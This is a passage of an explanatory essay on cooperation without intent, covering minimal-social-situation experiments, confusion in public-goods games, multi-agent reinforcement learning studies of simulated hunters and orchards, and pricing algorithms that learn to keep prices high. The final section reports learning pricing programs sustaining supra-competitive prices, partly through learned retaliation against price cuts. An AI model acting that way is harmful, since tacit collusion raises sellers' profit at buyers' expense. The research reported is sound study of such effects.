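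The rule's success depends on timing and group size, not on how considerate people are. Colman and colleagues describe a circle in which each person's choice rewards or punishes the next person along. When everyone chooses simultaneously, a circle of two, four or eight reaches mutual reward whatever the starting choices. A circle of three gets there only if all three begin with the same choice, which has a probability of one in four. For a circle of five, the probability of reaching mutual reward is one in sixteen. Anyone who compared groups by their joint reward might conclude that people in fours are more cooperative than people in threes or fives, even if everyone was following the same rule.

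### How often real people got there

Real people don't follow the rule that strictly. Colman and colleagues report that in a typical early experiment with pairs, the share of C choices reached about 75% after 200 rounds, and only a few pairs settled on C permanently. Kelley and colleagues also tested groups of three and four in 1962 and found that about 50% of choices were C, no better than chance.

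In most of those early experiments, the points were worth nothing, and an experimenter often delivered the results by hand once both people had pressed, so the timing may have been a clue that someone else was involved. Colman and colleagues instead used networked computers with random delays and paid 5 pence for each rewarding round. After 200 rounds, none of their 85 participants had guessed that anyone else affected their payments.

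The ten pairs in this experiment learned slowly. An ordinary comparison of the four blocks of 50 rounds narrowly missed statistical significance, but a more sensitive analysis of the whole series found an increase. The groups of three, four and six showed no learning. The result for the groups of four contradicts the strict rule's prediction, probably because one person's mistake passes to the others before anyone can learn from it.

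In the last 50 rounds, the pairs' choices fitted the rule 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random pressing. They usually repeated a rewarded choice, but after a round without payment they stayed with the same key at least as often as they switched.

Telling participants about each other made little difference. When Sidowski told some of his participants that they controlled each other's shocks and points, they chose C no more often. Kelley and colleagues found a small increase. Colman and colleagues told another five pairs that their computers were linked, and those pairs did slightly worse than the uninformed pairs. The sample was very small and the informed pairs were also younger, so it would be unwise to conclude that ignorance helps. Still, there is no sign that mutual reward required a desire to help the other person.

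Colman (2005), in *Evolution of Cooperation Without Awareness in Minimal Social Situations*, describes the result as a form of cooperation among agents who don't intend to cooperate. The pairs did coordinate. The correlation between partners' choices rose from 0.12 in the first 50 rounds to 0.42 in the last 50, while the correlation between the choices of people in different pairs stayed near zero. But each person benefited by accident from the other's search for points. They were independent learners, much like software agents that learn only from their own reward.

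### Giving money to a group

In public-goods games, players usually know they have partners, and the question is why they give those partners money. In a common version, four people each receive 20 units, which they can keep or contribute in any number to a shared project. The project pays every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed, so the contributor loses 0.6 units while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 units instead of 20. But whatever the others do, each player earns most by contributing nothing.

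People contribute anyway, and researchers have often taken this to mean that contributors care about others or about fairness. Contributors might also have misunderstood the game. In either case, the contribution raises group welfare by the same amount.

In 1995, the economist James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion. In one version of the game, he paid players according to how their earnings ranked within the group, so the group could gain nothing from contributions. Anyone who still contributed was probably making a mistake. He concluded that about three quarters of players were cooperative on average, and that about half of those were confused and the rest understood the incentives but gave out of some form of kindness.

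### A game disguised as a box

In 2013, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West hid the partners. They told some players that they could put virtual coins into a "black box" that would give uncertain returns. In fact, the box connected real people playing a public-goods game. With or without the disguise, players started by putting in about 40% to 50% of their coins, and the average fell to about 15% by the sixteenth and final round (summarised in Burton-Chellew and West, 2022, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*).

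The usual explanation for such a decline is that fair-minded people start generously and then cut back when others give less. The black box suggests that people may instead put in about half of their 20 coins because they don't know what to do with them, and then gradually learn that they earn more by putting in fewer.

How much generosity the contributions show depends on the *self-interested baseline*, which is what an agent concerned only with its own payoff would have done in the same situation. An egoist who understood the game perfectly would contribute nothing, so by that standard even the last 15% looks like generosity. Hardly any generosity is left to explain if the baseline is instead how real people behave when they are trying to earn money from a box whose workings they don't know.

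The match between the two curves doesn't prove that they have the same cause. Players who know about the group might start at 45% out of kindness, while those with a box might start there because they are guessing. Burton-Chellew and West accept that the similarity doesn't confirm that players in the ordinary game learn from their payoffs. An earlier paper, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), compared the standard game with a limited-information version and found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions usually attributed to conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. It concludes that cooperation and its decline are not purely a product of confusion and learning.

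The learning account predicts that contributions should fall more slowly when the loss from contributing is harder to notice. In a group of three with a return of 0.4, a player who contributes all 20 coins instead of none loses 12 coins. If the two groupmates contribute at random, they add between 0 and 16 coins to the player's income, so the loss is fairly easy to notice over several rounds. It is harder to notice with a return of 0.8, because the loss is only 4 coins and the groupmates can add as much as 32. It is also harder to notice in a group of twelve with a return of 0.4, because the loss is again 12 coins but the others can add as much as 88.

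Burton-Chellew and West tested these three versions with hidden computer players that contributed at random. After 16 rounds, the average contribution was 4.7 coins in the easy version and still nearly 10 in both hard ones. Other participants played the hard versions for 40 rounds, and their contributions ended at 6.2 and 5.4 coins. So people who are only trying to earn more for themselves can keep contributing about half their coins for many rounds.

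Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, also examined 237 published public-goods games and found that contributions declined more slowly when groups were larger or the return was higher. This fits the learning account, but I don't think it is strong evidence against kindness. A higher return makes giving cheaper, and a contribution to a larger group benefits more people, so a kind person would also have good reason to keep giving in those games.

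A version in which the return exceeds 1 is perhaps a better test. It turns the dilemma into a harmony game, in which contributing everything is best for both the player and the group, so selfish and generous players alike should do it. Yet many start by contributing less, which generosity can't explain, and then contribute moderately more as they gain experience.

### Being generous to a computer

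Another approach is to tell players that their partners are computers. *Burton-Chellew et al. 2016 PNAS* summarises an experiment in which Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West did this. They found that people fell into the same types with computers as with humans, including conditional cooperators and players who gave nothing. Those who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more, and the standard control questions didn't guarantee understanding.

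*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the comparison with 845 people, who each played with both humans and computers. Participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by their groupmates, from 0 to 20 units. They had read that the computers would choose at random and that, in those games, only the participant would earn anything.

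| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Gave more when groupmates gave more | 76% | 69% |
| Gave nothing in any case | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of the participants gave conditionally to humans and nothing to computers, as we would expect from people who understood the game and cared about fairness. Carelessness doesn't easily explain how the others behaved. 64 of the participants saw answer boxes already filled with zeros, and 70% of them changed at least some of the zeros to give money to a computer.

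The 7% figure is a strict measure of concern for others, though, because it excludes even a participant who gave 10 units to humans and 1 to computers. We could instead subtract the average of 6.0 units given to computers from the average of 6.8 given to humans, and attribute the remaining 0.8 to concern for others. That assumes people are equally confused in both games, and that kindness played no part in their giving to computers.

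One objection is that people might well treat a computer as a sort of person. In a prisoner's dilemma described in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, participants cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but defected 16% more often against a roulette wheel. The experimenters hadn't told them how the computer worked, whereas the 845 participants in the larger study knew that theirs chose at random, so the objection is weaker there. The larger study also includes a reply to it. If people are mistakenly kind to computers out of habit, they may also be mistakenly kind to strangers in a single anonymous game, and then generosity in the laboratory still wouldn't show what people deliberately choose for others.

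The black box avoids this problem because it gives players nobody to be kind to. But it also removes the instructions about the group, so it can't show how people interpret them. Hiding the partner from a language model involves the same trade-off.

### Does better training remove the confusion?

If confusion causes people to contribute, explaining the game properly should change how much they contribute. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies maximise their own income and the group's. The information had no statistically significant effect on their contributions, and Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain why people contribute. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest version of the confusion account, although people don't always take in what an experimenter tells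 them.

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training in two experiments. People contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the distribution of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that contributions to computers mainly reflect social norms, and argue that choices in such experiments do reveal people's motives.

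The study of 845 people also found a significant difference between how participants treated humans and computers, so such a difference can't resolve the dispute. Both sides can accept that people treat humans somewhat better. They disagree about how to interpret the money that goes to the computers, and about how many participants understood the game.

Two letters in reply to Wang and colleagues address whether participants understood the game. Participants had to pass a quiz before they could start. Wang and colleagues then asked them how much they should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others contributed 30 units, and almost everybody answered correctly. But in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point to another question, which Wang and colleagues took from the 2016 experiment. It asks whether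 the amount that maximises a player's earnings in one round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74% of participants in the second experiment got this wrong.

Somebody who believed that their own contribution influenced what the others gave in the same round could pass the other question but fail this one. They might contribute to earn more, and an observer would mistake this for kindness. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers and player type, but as Strømland and colleagues note, they could easily have missed one with 72 participants.

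Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the extra training had reduced confusion because they had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training. Fosgaard and Wengström also find it odd to dismiss confusion when people gave substantial amounts to computers.

Longer instructions don't always help people understand a game. In an online experiment, *Is intuition really cooperative?* counted people as understanding the game only if they knew both what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. With short instructions 43.3% did, and with long ones only 31.8%. People who misunderstand a game may not know that they do, which could explain why only 2.8% of participants in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*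 reported that they hadn't fully understood the task.

| How researchers measured misunderstanding | Share who misunderstood |
|---|---|
| Players' own reports, in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* | 2.8% |
| Best contribution if the others give 30 units, in Wang and colleagues | 2.5% and 4% |
| A similar question to 2,042 people, reported by Strømland and colleagues | About 40% |
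| Best choice for oneself and for the group, short instructions, in *Is intuition really cooperative?* | 56.7% |
| Whether the best contribution depends on the others, in the second experiment by Wang and colleagues | 74% |

These studies used different participants and instructions, so the differences aren't only due to the questions. But the 4% and the 74% both come from the same participants, which suggests that "confusion" covers several kinds of mistake.

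In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues still hold that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and they make a similar argument in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't show how many people were confused in the hundreds of earlier ones. Well-trained players could be kind even if most untrained players were guessing.

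People's accounts of their own motives don't clearly support kindness as the explanation either. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, most participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. Contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what others had contributed.

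A more decisive experiment would recruit many people who answer both disputed questions correctly and have them play with humans, computers and a black box. If they gave generously to humans and almost nothing in the other two cases, it would be hard to attribute their generosity to confusion. If they still gave to the computers, confusion about the payoffs would be a poor explanation, but the experiment would not show whether they were following a norm or trying to be kind to a machine.

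## Simulated hunters and other agents that learn separately

A researcher can stop simulated predators from sharing a catch by changing a line of code, then see whether the ones that drive prey toward the others keep doing so. This test can't be run on wild chimpanzees, because nobody can stop them from sharing meat. The researcher also knows exactly what each simulated predator observes and what earns it a reward, while fieldworkers have to guess these things about the animals they study.

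### What an independent learner does

Most of the agents in these simulations use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. An independent learner repeats the same steps many thousands of times:

1. It observes its surroundings, including any other agents in view.
2. It estimates how much reward each possible move will eventually bring, and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. Now and then it moves at random instead, in case something else works better.
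3. It receives a reward, if there is one, and observes the new situation.
4. It adjusts its estimate for the move it made.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write the last step as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of move a in situation s, r is the reward, and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate shifts with each update. The discount factor γ is below 1, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. Over time, the agent learns to choose moves that maximise its own expected discounted reward.

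Suppose a predator waits beside a gap, a move it values at 0.20. It gets no immediate reward, but the prey turns towards it, and the predator values its best move in the new situation at 0.50. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the estimate for waiting moves a tenth of the way from 0.20 to 0.45 (0.9 × 0.50), so it becomes 0.225.

The partner's reward doesn't appear in this calculation. The prey may have turned because the partner was chasing it, but the predator learns only that waiting in situations like this one brings reward. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, so waiting at a gap that used to bring reward may stop doing so when the partner takes a different route.

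It's easy to run three things together here:

- Learning separately means that an agent adjusts its behaviour only from its own experience.
- Being rewarded separately means that an agent earns a reward only for what it achieves itself, such as its own catch.
- Acting without regard to others means that an agent would make the same moves wherever the others were and whatever they did.

Two predators can learn separately even if both earn a reward whenever either makes a kill. A predator that learns separately and eats only what it catches may still watch its partner closely, because the partner's position helps predict where the prey will run.

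### Wolves with two rules

Simulated predators can look like a team without learning anything. In *Wolf-Pack (Canis lupus) Hunting Strategies Emerge From Simple Rules in Computational Simulations*, Muro, Escobedo and colleagues (2011) gave every wolf the same two rules. A wolf moves towards the prey until it reaches a minimum safe distance. Once there, it moves away from other wolves that are also near that distance. The wolves have no leader and don't communicate, yet they track, pursue and surround the prey much as real packs do.

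These two rules explain why the wolves surround the prey. If five wolves arrive from the same side, the first rule keeps them near the prey while the second pushes them apart, so they spread around it in both directions. Evenly spaced, they would be 72 degrees apart. *Wolf hunting strategy follows simple rules* (2011), a news report on the study, adds that a wolf backing away from its neighbours sometimes ended up in the path of the escaping prey, as if it had planned an ambush. An observer using Boesch and Boesch's scale might well score this as collaboration.

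These wolves neither learn nor earn rewards, but they do take account of one another, because the second rule depends entirely on the other wolves' positions. They coordinate, in the broad sense, without aiming at anything. Escobedo, Muro and colleagues (2014), in *Group size, individual role differentiation and effectiveness of cooperation*, also got realistic grouping from a model with no force pulling the wolves towards one another. Presumably their common attraction to the prey was enough to keep them together.

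Agents that actually ignore the others can also help a group. *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning* mentions simulations with "lazy chasers" that wander at random and stay roughly in place. They can make the whole group more efficient because the other chasers then form a pincer movement around the target.

This shows that simple rules are enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that real wolves use them, because a wolf that plans its ambushes might move in the same way.

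### Apples, beams and wolves that wait

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents, each learning separately, on two games in a small grid world. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a set time. Each player earns 1 point for every apple it collects and none for the other player's apples. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. A hit earns no points, but it leaves more apples for the shooter.

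The researchers counted how often players fired the beam under each learned policy, or way of behaving. They treated frequent firing as defection and peaceful collecting as cooperation. After 40 million steps of training, the players were more aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer.

Peaceful collecting is cooperation only in a loose sense because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, it hardly depends on what the other player does. When apples grow back faster than a player can pick them, neither player has a reason to fire. Two players who ignore each other will then look perfectly cooperative, though Keohane would call this harmony rather than cooperation.

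The label makes more sense in the researchers' next step. They took policies learned in rich and in poor surroundings, matched them against one another and recorded the rewards. Where the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, so playing peacefully meant passing up a gain. But the peaceful players had learned their policies where firing was pointless, so they hadn't learned to pass up anything.

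In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius earns a reward, and the reward is higher if both are within it, supposedly because two wolves can better defend the carcass from scavengers. The wolves learn separately, but their rewards are not fully separate, since a wolf can earn something from its partner's catch. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at each capture. This average rose when they increased the bonus for a joint capture or enlarged the radius.

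Part of the effect of the radius may be due to chance. If the radius covered 10% of the map and the second wolf wandered at random, there would be an average of 1.1 wolves at each capture. If it covered 40%, there would be 1.4, even though neither wolf had changed its behaviour. But Leibo and colleagues also saw strategies that are harder to explain by chance. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before capturing it.

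How cooperative the agents looked depended on which behaviour was harder to learn. Agents with larger neural networks looked less cooperative in Gathering, where they fired more often, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they hunted alone less often. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and that joining a partner is harder to learn than hunting alone.

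Leibo and colleagues' agents defected more readily in both games when they gave more weight to the future, whereas a selfish player who looks far enough ahead will cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

### An orchard saved by fighting

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a larger group and apples that can run out. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if there are more than four apples nearby, but only a 1% chance if there are one or two. An apple therefore takes about 10 steps to regrow in a full patch and about 100 in a nearly bare one. If there are no apples nearby, nothing grows until the next episode.

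Each agent again learns separately and earns rewards only for its own apples. It can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe how such a group is doing, so they use four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward that all the agents collect per step.
- Equality is 1 − ΣΣ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2NΣRᵢ), where Rᵢ is what agent i collects and N is the number of agents. It is 1 if everyone gets the same, and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve takes everything.
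- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If they strip the orchard early in the episode, it is low.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out. If twelve agents are each hit ten times in 1,000 steps, they lose 3,000 agent-steps out of 12,000, and peace is 9.

The group went through three phases during training. At first the agents moved at random and picked apples when they came across them, and efficiency was close to its peak. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard roughly halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

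Efficiency began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, because the agents had started to fire the time-out beam at each other. An agent in time-out can't pick apples, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. Efficiency eventually rose slightly above its original level, while peace steadily declined. In a version without the beam, the agents kept using up their apples early.

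Group reward was therefore about equally high when the agents were moving around clumsily and when they were often firing at each other. Measuring cooperation by how peaceful the agents were would work no better, because they hardly fired while they were destroying the orchard. Firing a beam counts as defection in Gathering, but here it protects the resource all the agents depend on.

This doesn't make the shooters public-spirited. Late in training, an agent whose policy used the beam earned more than one whose policy didn't, no matter how many others used it, so a selfish agent would always choose to shoot. The average reward would have been highest with seven agents that didn't shoot.

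In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested sustainably there because it had that territory to defend, while the others stripped most of the rest. When every agent had a beam and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time.

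Both 2017 studies used very small neural networks, typically with two layers of 32 units, so they are a poor guide to what today's systems can do. But their problem with measurement doesn't depend on the size of the network, and the studies are still common reference points. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for example, cites both.

### What happens when predators share the catch

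Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, tested simulated predators with and without food sharing. One, two or three predators chased one prey around a square for up to 30 seconds. The predators accelerated faster than the prey, equally fast or more slowly. In the "individual" condition, only the predator that made the catch earned a point, while in the "shared" condition every predator earned one. A lone predator had no one to share with, so there were 15 combinations of group size, acceleration and sharing.

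Tsutsui and colleagues trained every agent separately in every condition, with no shared networks or value estimates. Only the second of the three distinctions changed. The predators could also see one another's positions and speeds, so they could respond to them.

When the predators were as fast as the prey or faster, even a lone one caught it 99% of the time, and partners made little difference. When they were slower than the prey, a lone predator rarely succeeded, and success rose with each extra predator. Tsutsui and colleagues compared this with what the same number of predators would achieve by hunting independently, much as in the calculation for the wild dogs. The slow groups did much better than independent hunters would in every condition except the one in which two predators hunted for individual rewards.

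To look for roles, the researchers mapped where each agent spent its time. When two predators were rewarded individually, both their maps correlated strongly with the prey's (0.83 and 0.78). When they shared rewards, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator still chased the prey, while the other mostly stayed in a particular area and cut off the prey's escape.

One of the simulated predators took up a blocker's position only when the predators shared the catch. This supports the suspicion that a real driver or blocker may be working for its share of the meat. The predators' habits also carried over to unfamiliar prey. When ten men each controlled the prey with a joystick for 50 episodes per condition, larger groups of predators again caught it more often and more quickly.

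With three predators, however, sharing the reward made little difference to their success. Even when they earned nothing from another's catch, some predators used the edge of the square and the others' movements to block the prey's escape. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* doubted that this could be called cooperation without a shared reward. Tsutsui and colleagues accepted that it might be a more limited form of cooperation, and compared it to the way groupers hunt with moray eels.

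*Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) had reached almost the opposite conclusion. In its simulations, selfish predators coordinated robustly, while shared rewards led to free-riding. The benefit of adding predators levelled off at a small group size. When rewards were shared, coordination was not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one predator could do better by changing only its own behaviour. This study, too, compares ways of rewarding predators and doesn't test the effect of learning separately, since some multi-agent learning methods pool information between agents during training.

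The two results may be compatible, because sharing rewards both a predator that helps without catching anything and one that does nothing.

In a hypothetical hunt, two predators can each chase prey worth 12 points, and a predator loses 1 point by chasing. If both chase, they succeed 60% of the time and each is equally likely to make the catch. If only one chases, it succeeds 50% of the time. When both chase, each gains 2.6 points on average, whether the catcher eats everything or the two share equally. If one hangs back while the other chases, it gets nothing when the catcher eats everything, so it does better by chasing. If they share, it gets half the prey half the time, an average of 3 points, so it does better by hanging back.

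In Tsutsui and colleagues' simulation, predators gain a point for a catch and lose one for leaving the square, but chasing carries no penalty. The researchers list energy among the things they left out. A predator therefore saves nothing by idling, which may be why they found a benefit from sharing but no temptation to idle.

Evolutionary models, in which agents inherit their strategies instead of learning them, can also favour sharing. In *The effects of social rank and payoff structure*, group hunting declined as agents became less tolerant of sharing the food, especially among those of low rank. An agent gains little from joining a hunt if others then drive it off the carcass.

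Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that predators are more likely to take different roles if their prey is hard to catch alone and if they share food. The wild dogs that Hubel and colleagues followed seem to meet both conditions, since most of their chases failed and the pack ate together, yet they showed no sign of taking different roles. One difference is that the simulated predators had only one prey to chase, whereas each dog could chase its own.

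### Does the network model its partner?

Tsutsui and colleagues originally claimed that their predators hunted together without high-level cognition such as sharing intentions or modelling what others can do. The reviewers objected that a predator with no explicit model of its partner may still have an implicit one in the weights of its neural network. A predator that has hunted with the same partner for a million episodes would almost have to take some account of what the partner usually does to estimate the value of waiting by a gap. One reviewer suggested checking whether a simple statistical model could extract this information from the network.

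The researchers agreed that this was hard to rule out and narrowed their claim. They now say that the predators lack anything comparable to theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, and that their agents certainly don't infer mental states.

That weaker claim is reasonable, though "certain" is rather strong for a network whose contents are hard to check. A better argument may be that the network receives only the current positions and velocities, with no record of earlier moments in the hunt. It can come to reflect what a partner usually does from a given position, but it can't adjust to a partner that has been unusually timid during the current hunt. The predators also discounted future rewards steeply. With a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, a catch one second away counted for only about 35% of its value.

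When predators shared rewards, their networks' internal states could be sorted by each predator's distance from the prey, including the partner's. They couldn't be sorted as clearly when rewards were individual. This fits the idea that information about the partner's chances is more useful to a predator that is rewarded for its partner's catch. But one reviewer found the evidence unconvincing, and the researchers conceded that it was only correlational. They also hand-coded predators that followed distance-based rules, and these behaved much like the trained ones, as we would expect from Muro and colleagues' wolves.

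An agent can model its partner without caring about it. For example, a predator with a perfect model of its partner could use that model to steal the catch.

### Was the help reinforced because it helped?

West and colleagues' selection-based definition carries over to training fairly naturally, with reinforcement in place of natural selection. The Question to ask about a helpful act is whether it raised the agent's reward *because* another agent benefited. Asking only whether the agent kept doing it for the others' benefit or its own doesn't identify cooperation, because an independent learner keeps only what raises its own reward. Natural selection likewise keeps only what leads to more offspring.

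Two predators in the same situation can differ on this. Each can chase the prey or wait by a gap, and the percentages show how likely each move is to lead to a catch by the predator itself or by its partner. A predator earns 1 only for its own catch under individual rewards, but for any catch under shared rewards.

| Move | Own catch | Partner's catch | Value, individual reward | Value, shared reward |
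|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Wait by the gap | 35% | 45% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Wait by the gap, after a wall moves | 35% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.40 |

At first, both predators learn to wait by the gap, succeed equally often, and benefit their partners equally. But under individual rewards, waiting is rewarded only because it increases the predator's own catches. The partner's extra catches are a by-product, so the behaviour fails the test. Under shared rewards, waiting earns 0.20 more reward than chasing, and the behaviour passes because 0.15 of that comes from the partner's extra catches.

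The difference shows only when the situation changes. If somebody moves a wall so that waiting by the gap now ruins the partner's chances, the predator with individual rewards has no reason to stop, since 0.35 is still more than 0.30. The predator with shared rewards should go back to chasing, because 0.40 is less than 0.60, but only if it is still learning. If training has finished, both may keep waiting by the gap as they learned to, and a test on the finished agents could miss the difference.

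Firing beams in Perolat and colleagues' orchard clearly fails the test for cooperation. It benefited the shooter by removing a competitor, not by giving the other survivors more apples.

Wolfpack is less clear. A wolf that waits for its partner before making the capture gets the joint bonus because the partner is nearby, not because the partner eats. If the partner's behaviour were fixed, the first wolf would wait for it even if the partner got no reward. But the partner is learning too, and it comes only because it is rewarded for coming. If the researchers stopped rewarding it, it would eventually stay away, and waiting would no longer bring the first wolf the bonus. The partner's gain therefore helps explain why the first wolf keeps waiting, just as B's gain explains A's extra waste in West and colleagues' example of the two bacteria. The learning rule contains no term for the partner's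 gain, which affects the first wolf only through what the partner learns to do.

The same complication applies to a shared catch. A blocker earns 1 point when its partner catches the prey, and that point could represent the blocker's own portion of the meat or a concern for whether the partner eats. Tsutsui and colleagues intend it to represent the meat, but the learning rule and the behaviour would be the same either way. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to reward them separately, for instance by training a blocker that earns a point when its partner eats and the blocker itself goes hungry. A researcher who controls the training can easily do this with simulated predators, and with pricing programs that learn separately.

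## Pricing algorithms that earn sellers more than competition would

When two shops' pricing programs both settle on a high price, the shops gain at their customers' expense. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out a research agenda for getting AI systems to cooperate, but mentions pricing as a setting where people generally want them not to.

The sellers' higher joint profit does not show why their programs keep prices high. Each program might do so because the other would retaliate against a cut, or because it has not learned that it could earn more by charging less.

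### The profit-gain index

Researchers often put the sellers' gain on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a seller earns when every seller charges its best price for a single round, given what the others charge. Monopoly profit is what it would earn if one owner set all the prices to maximise total profit. Suppose a shop would earn £100 a day under competition and £150 under monopoly, and actually earns £140. It earns £40 of the £50 difference, so its profit gain is 80%, although its profit is only 40% above the competitive level.

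The index measures outcomes for the sellers only. It doesn't show what buyers lose or why prices are high.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested pricing programs in a simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 each to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In each round, both programs choose at the same time from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

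Each program stores only the two prices from the previous round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation, it estimates how much each of the 15 prices will eventually earn, which makes 3,375 estimates. The programs are independent learners that update these estimates by the same rule as Leibo and colleagues' agents, with profit as the reward. They choose prices at random at first and experiment less and less over time. A session ends when, for both programs, the price with the highest estimate in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, sessions lasted 850,000 rounds on average.

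Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85%. With three sellers it fell to 64%, and with four to 56%. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

The demand formula can also be used to estimate roughly how full monopoly pricing would affect buyers. With 1,000 potential customers, each seller would earn about 223 per round under competition and 337 under monopoly. The two sellers together would gain about 230, while buyers would lose about 390 by the standard measure for this kind of demand. Monopoly pricing would therefore raise the welfare of the sellers as a group but lower the combined welfare of sellers and buyers.

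### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, call high prices collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them. A seller in such a scheme keeps its price high because it would lose more from the other sellers' response to a price cut than it would gain from the cut. This requires no goodwill and is close to Keohane's idea of cooperation backed by threats.

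The researchers looked for such a scheme by waiting until the programs had settled and then forcing one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program kept using the strategy it had learned, and the first program returned to its own in the next round.

In sessions where both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, a forced cut by one led the other to drop its price to about 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut brought in extra sales for one round but reduced the cutter's profit by 3–4% over the longer run. Across all sessions of the main experiment, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

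When the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this pattern but a system drifting back to its resting point would not. They also found higher profit gains with the settings that produced harsher responses.

Two further checks support their reading. Programs that gave little weight to future profit had little to lose from retaliation, and their profit gain fell to 16% at one low weight. A gain of up to about 12% could come just from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Programs without memory can't retaliate, and they also made only modest gains.

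### High prices without retaliation

Other programs charge high prices even though they can't retaliate. One reason is that they stop experimenting too soon. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes documented such prices, and in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues looked for the cause. They used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who will pay up to 2. Competition should push the price down almost to 1. Programs that had no memory but experimented at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

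Other programs in the same market made no random experiments and started with unrealistically high estimates of what each price would earn. When a program first tries a price, it earns less than estimated, so it lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. The search ends when the estimates have fallen to what the program actually earns. A program can abandon a price that would have been profitable because it tried that price when its rival was charging even less, and nothing prompts it to try again. These programs settled on prices well above cost. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that Abada and Lambin also traced seemingly collusive prices to a lack of exploration.

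Programs that experiment a great deal can also learn the wrong lesson if they experiment at the same time. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers whose programs ignore each other's prices. Each program scores every price by its average profit so far plus a bonus of about √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times it has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The bonus makes the program return to prices it has rarely tried, but the method involves almost no randomness, so two programs with similar histories tend to try the same prices together.

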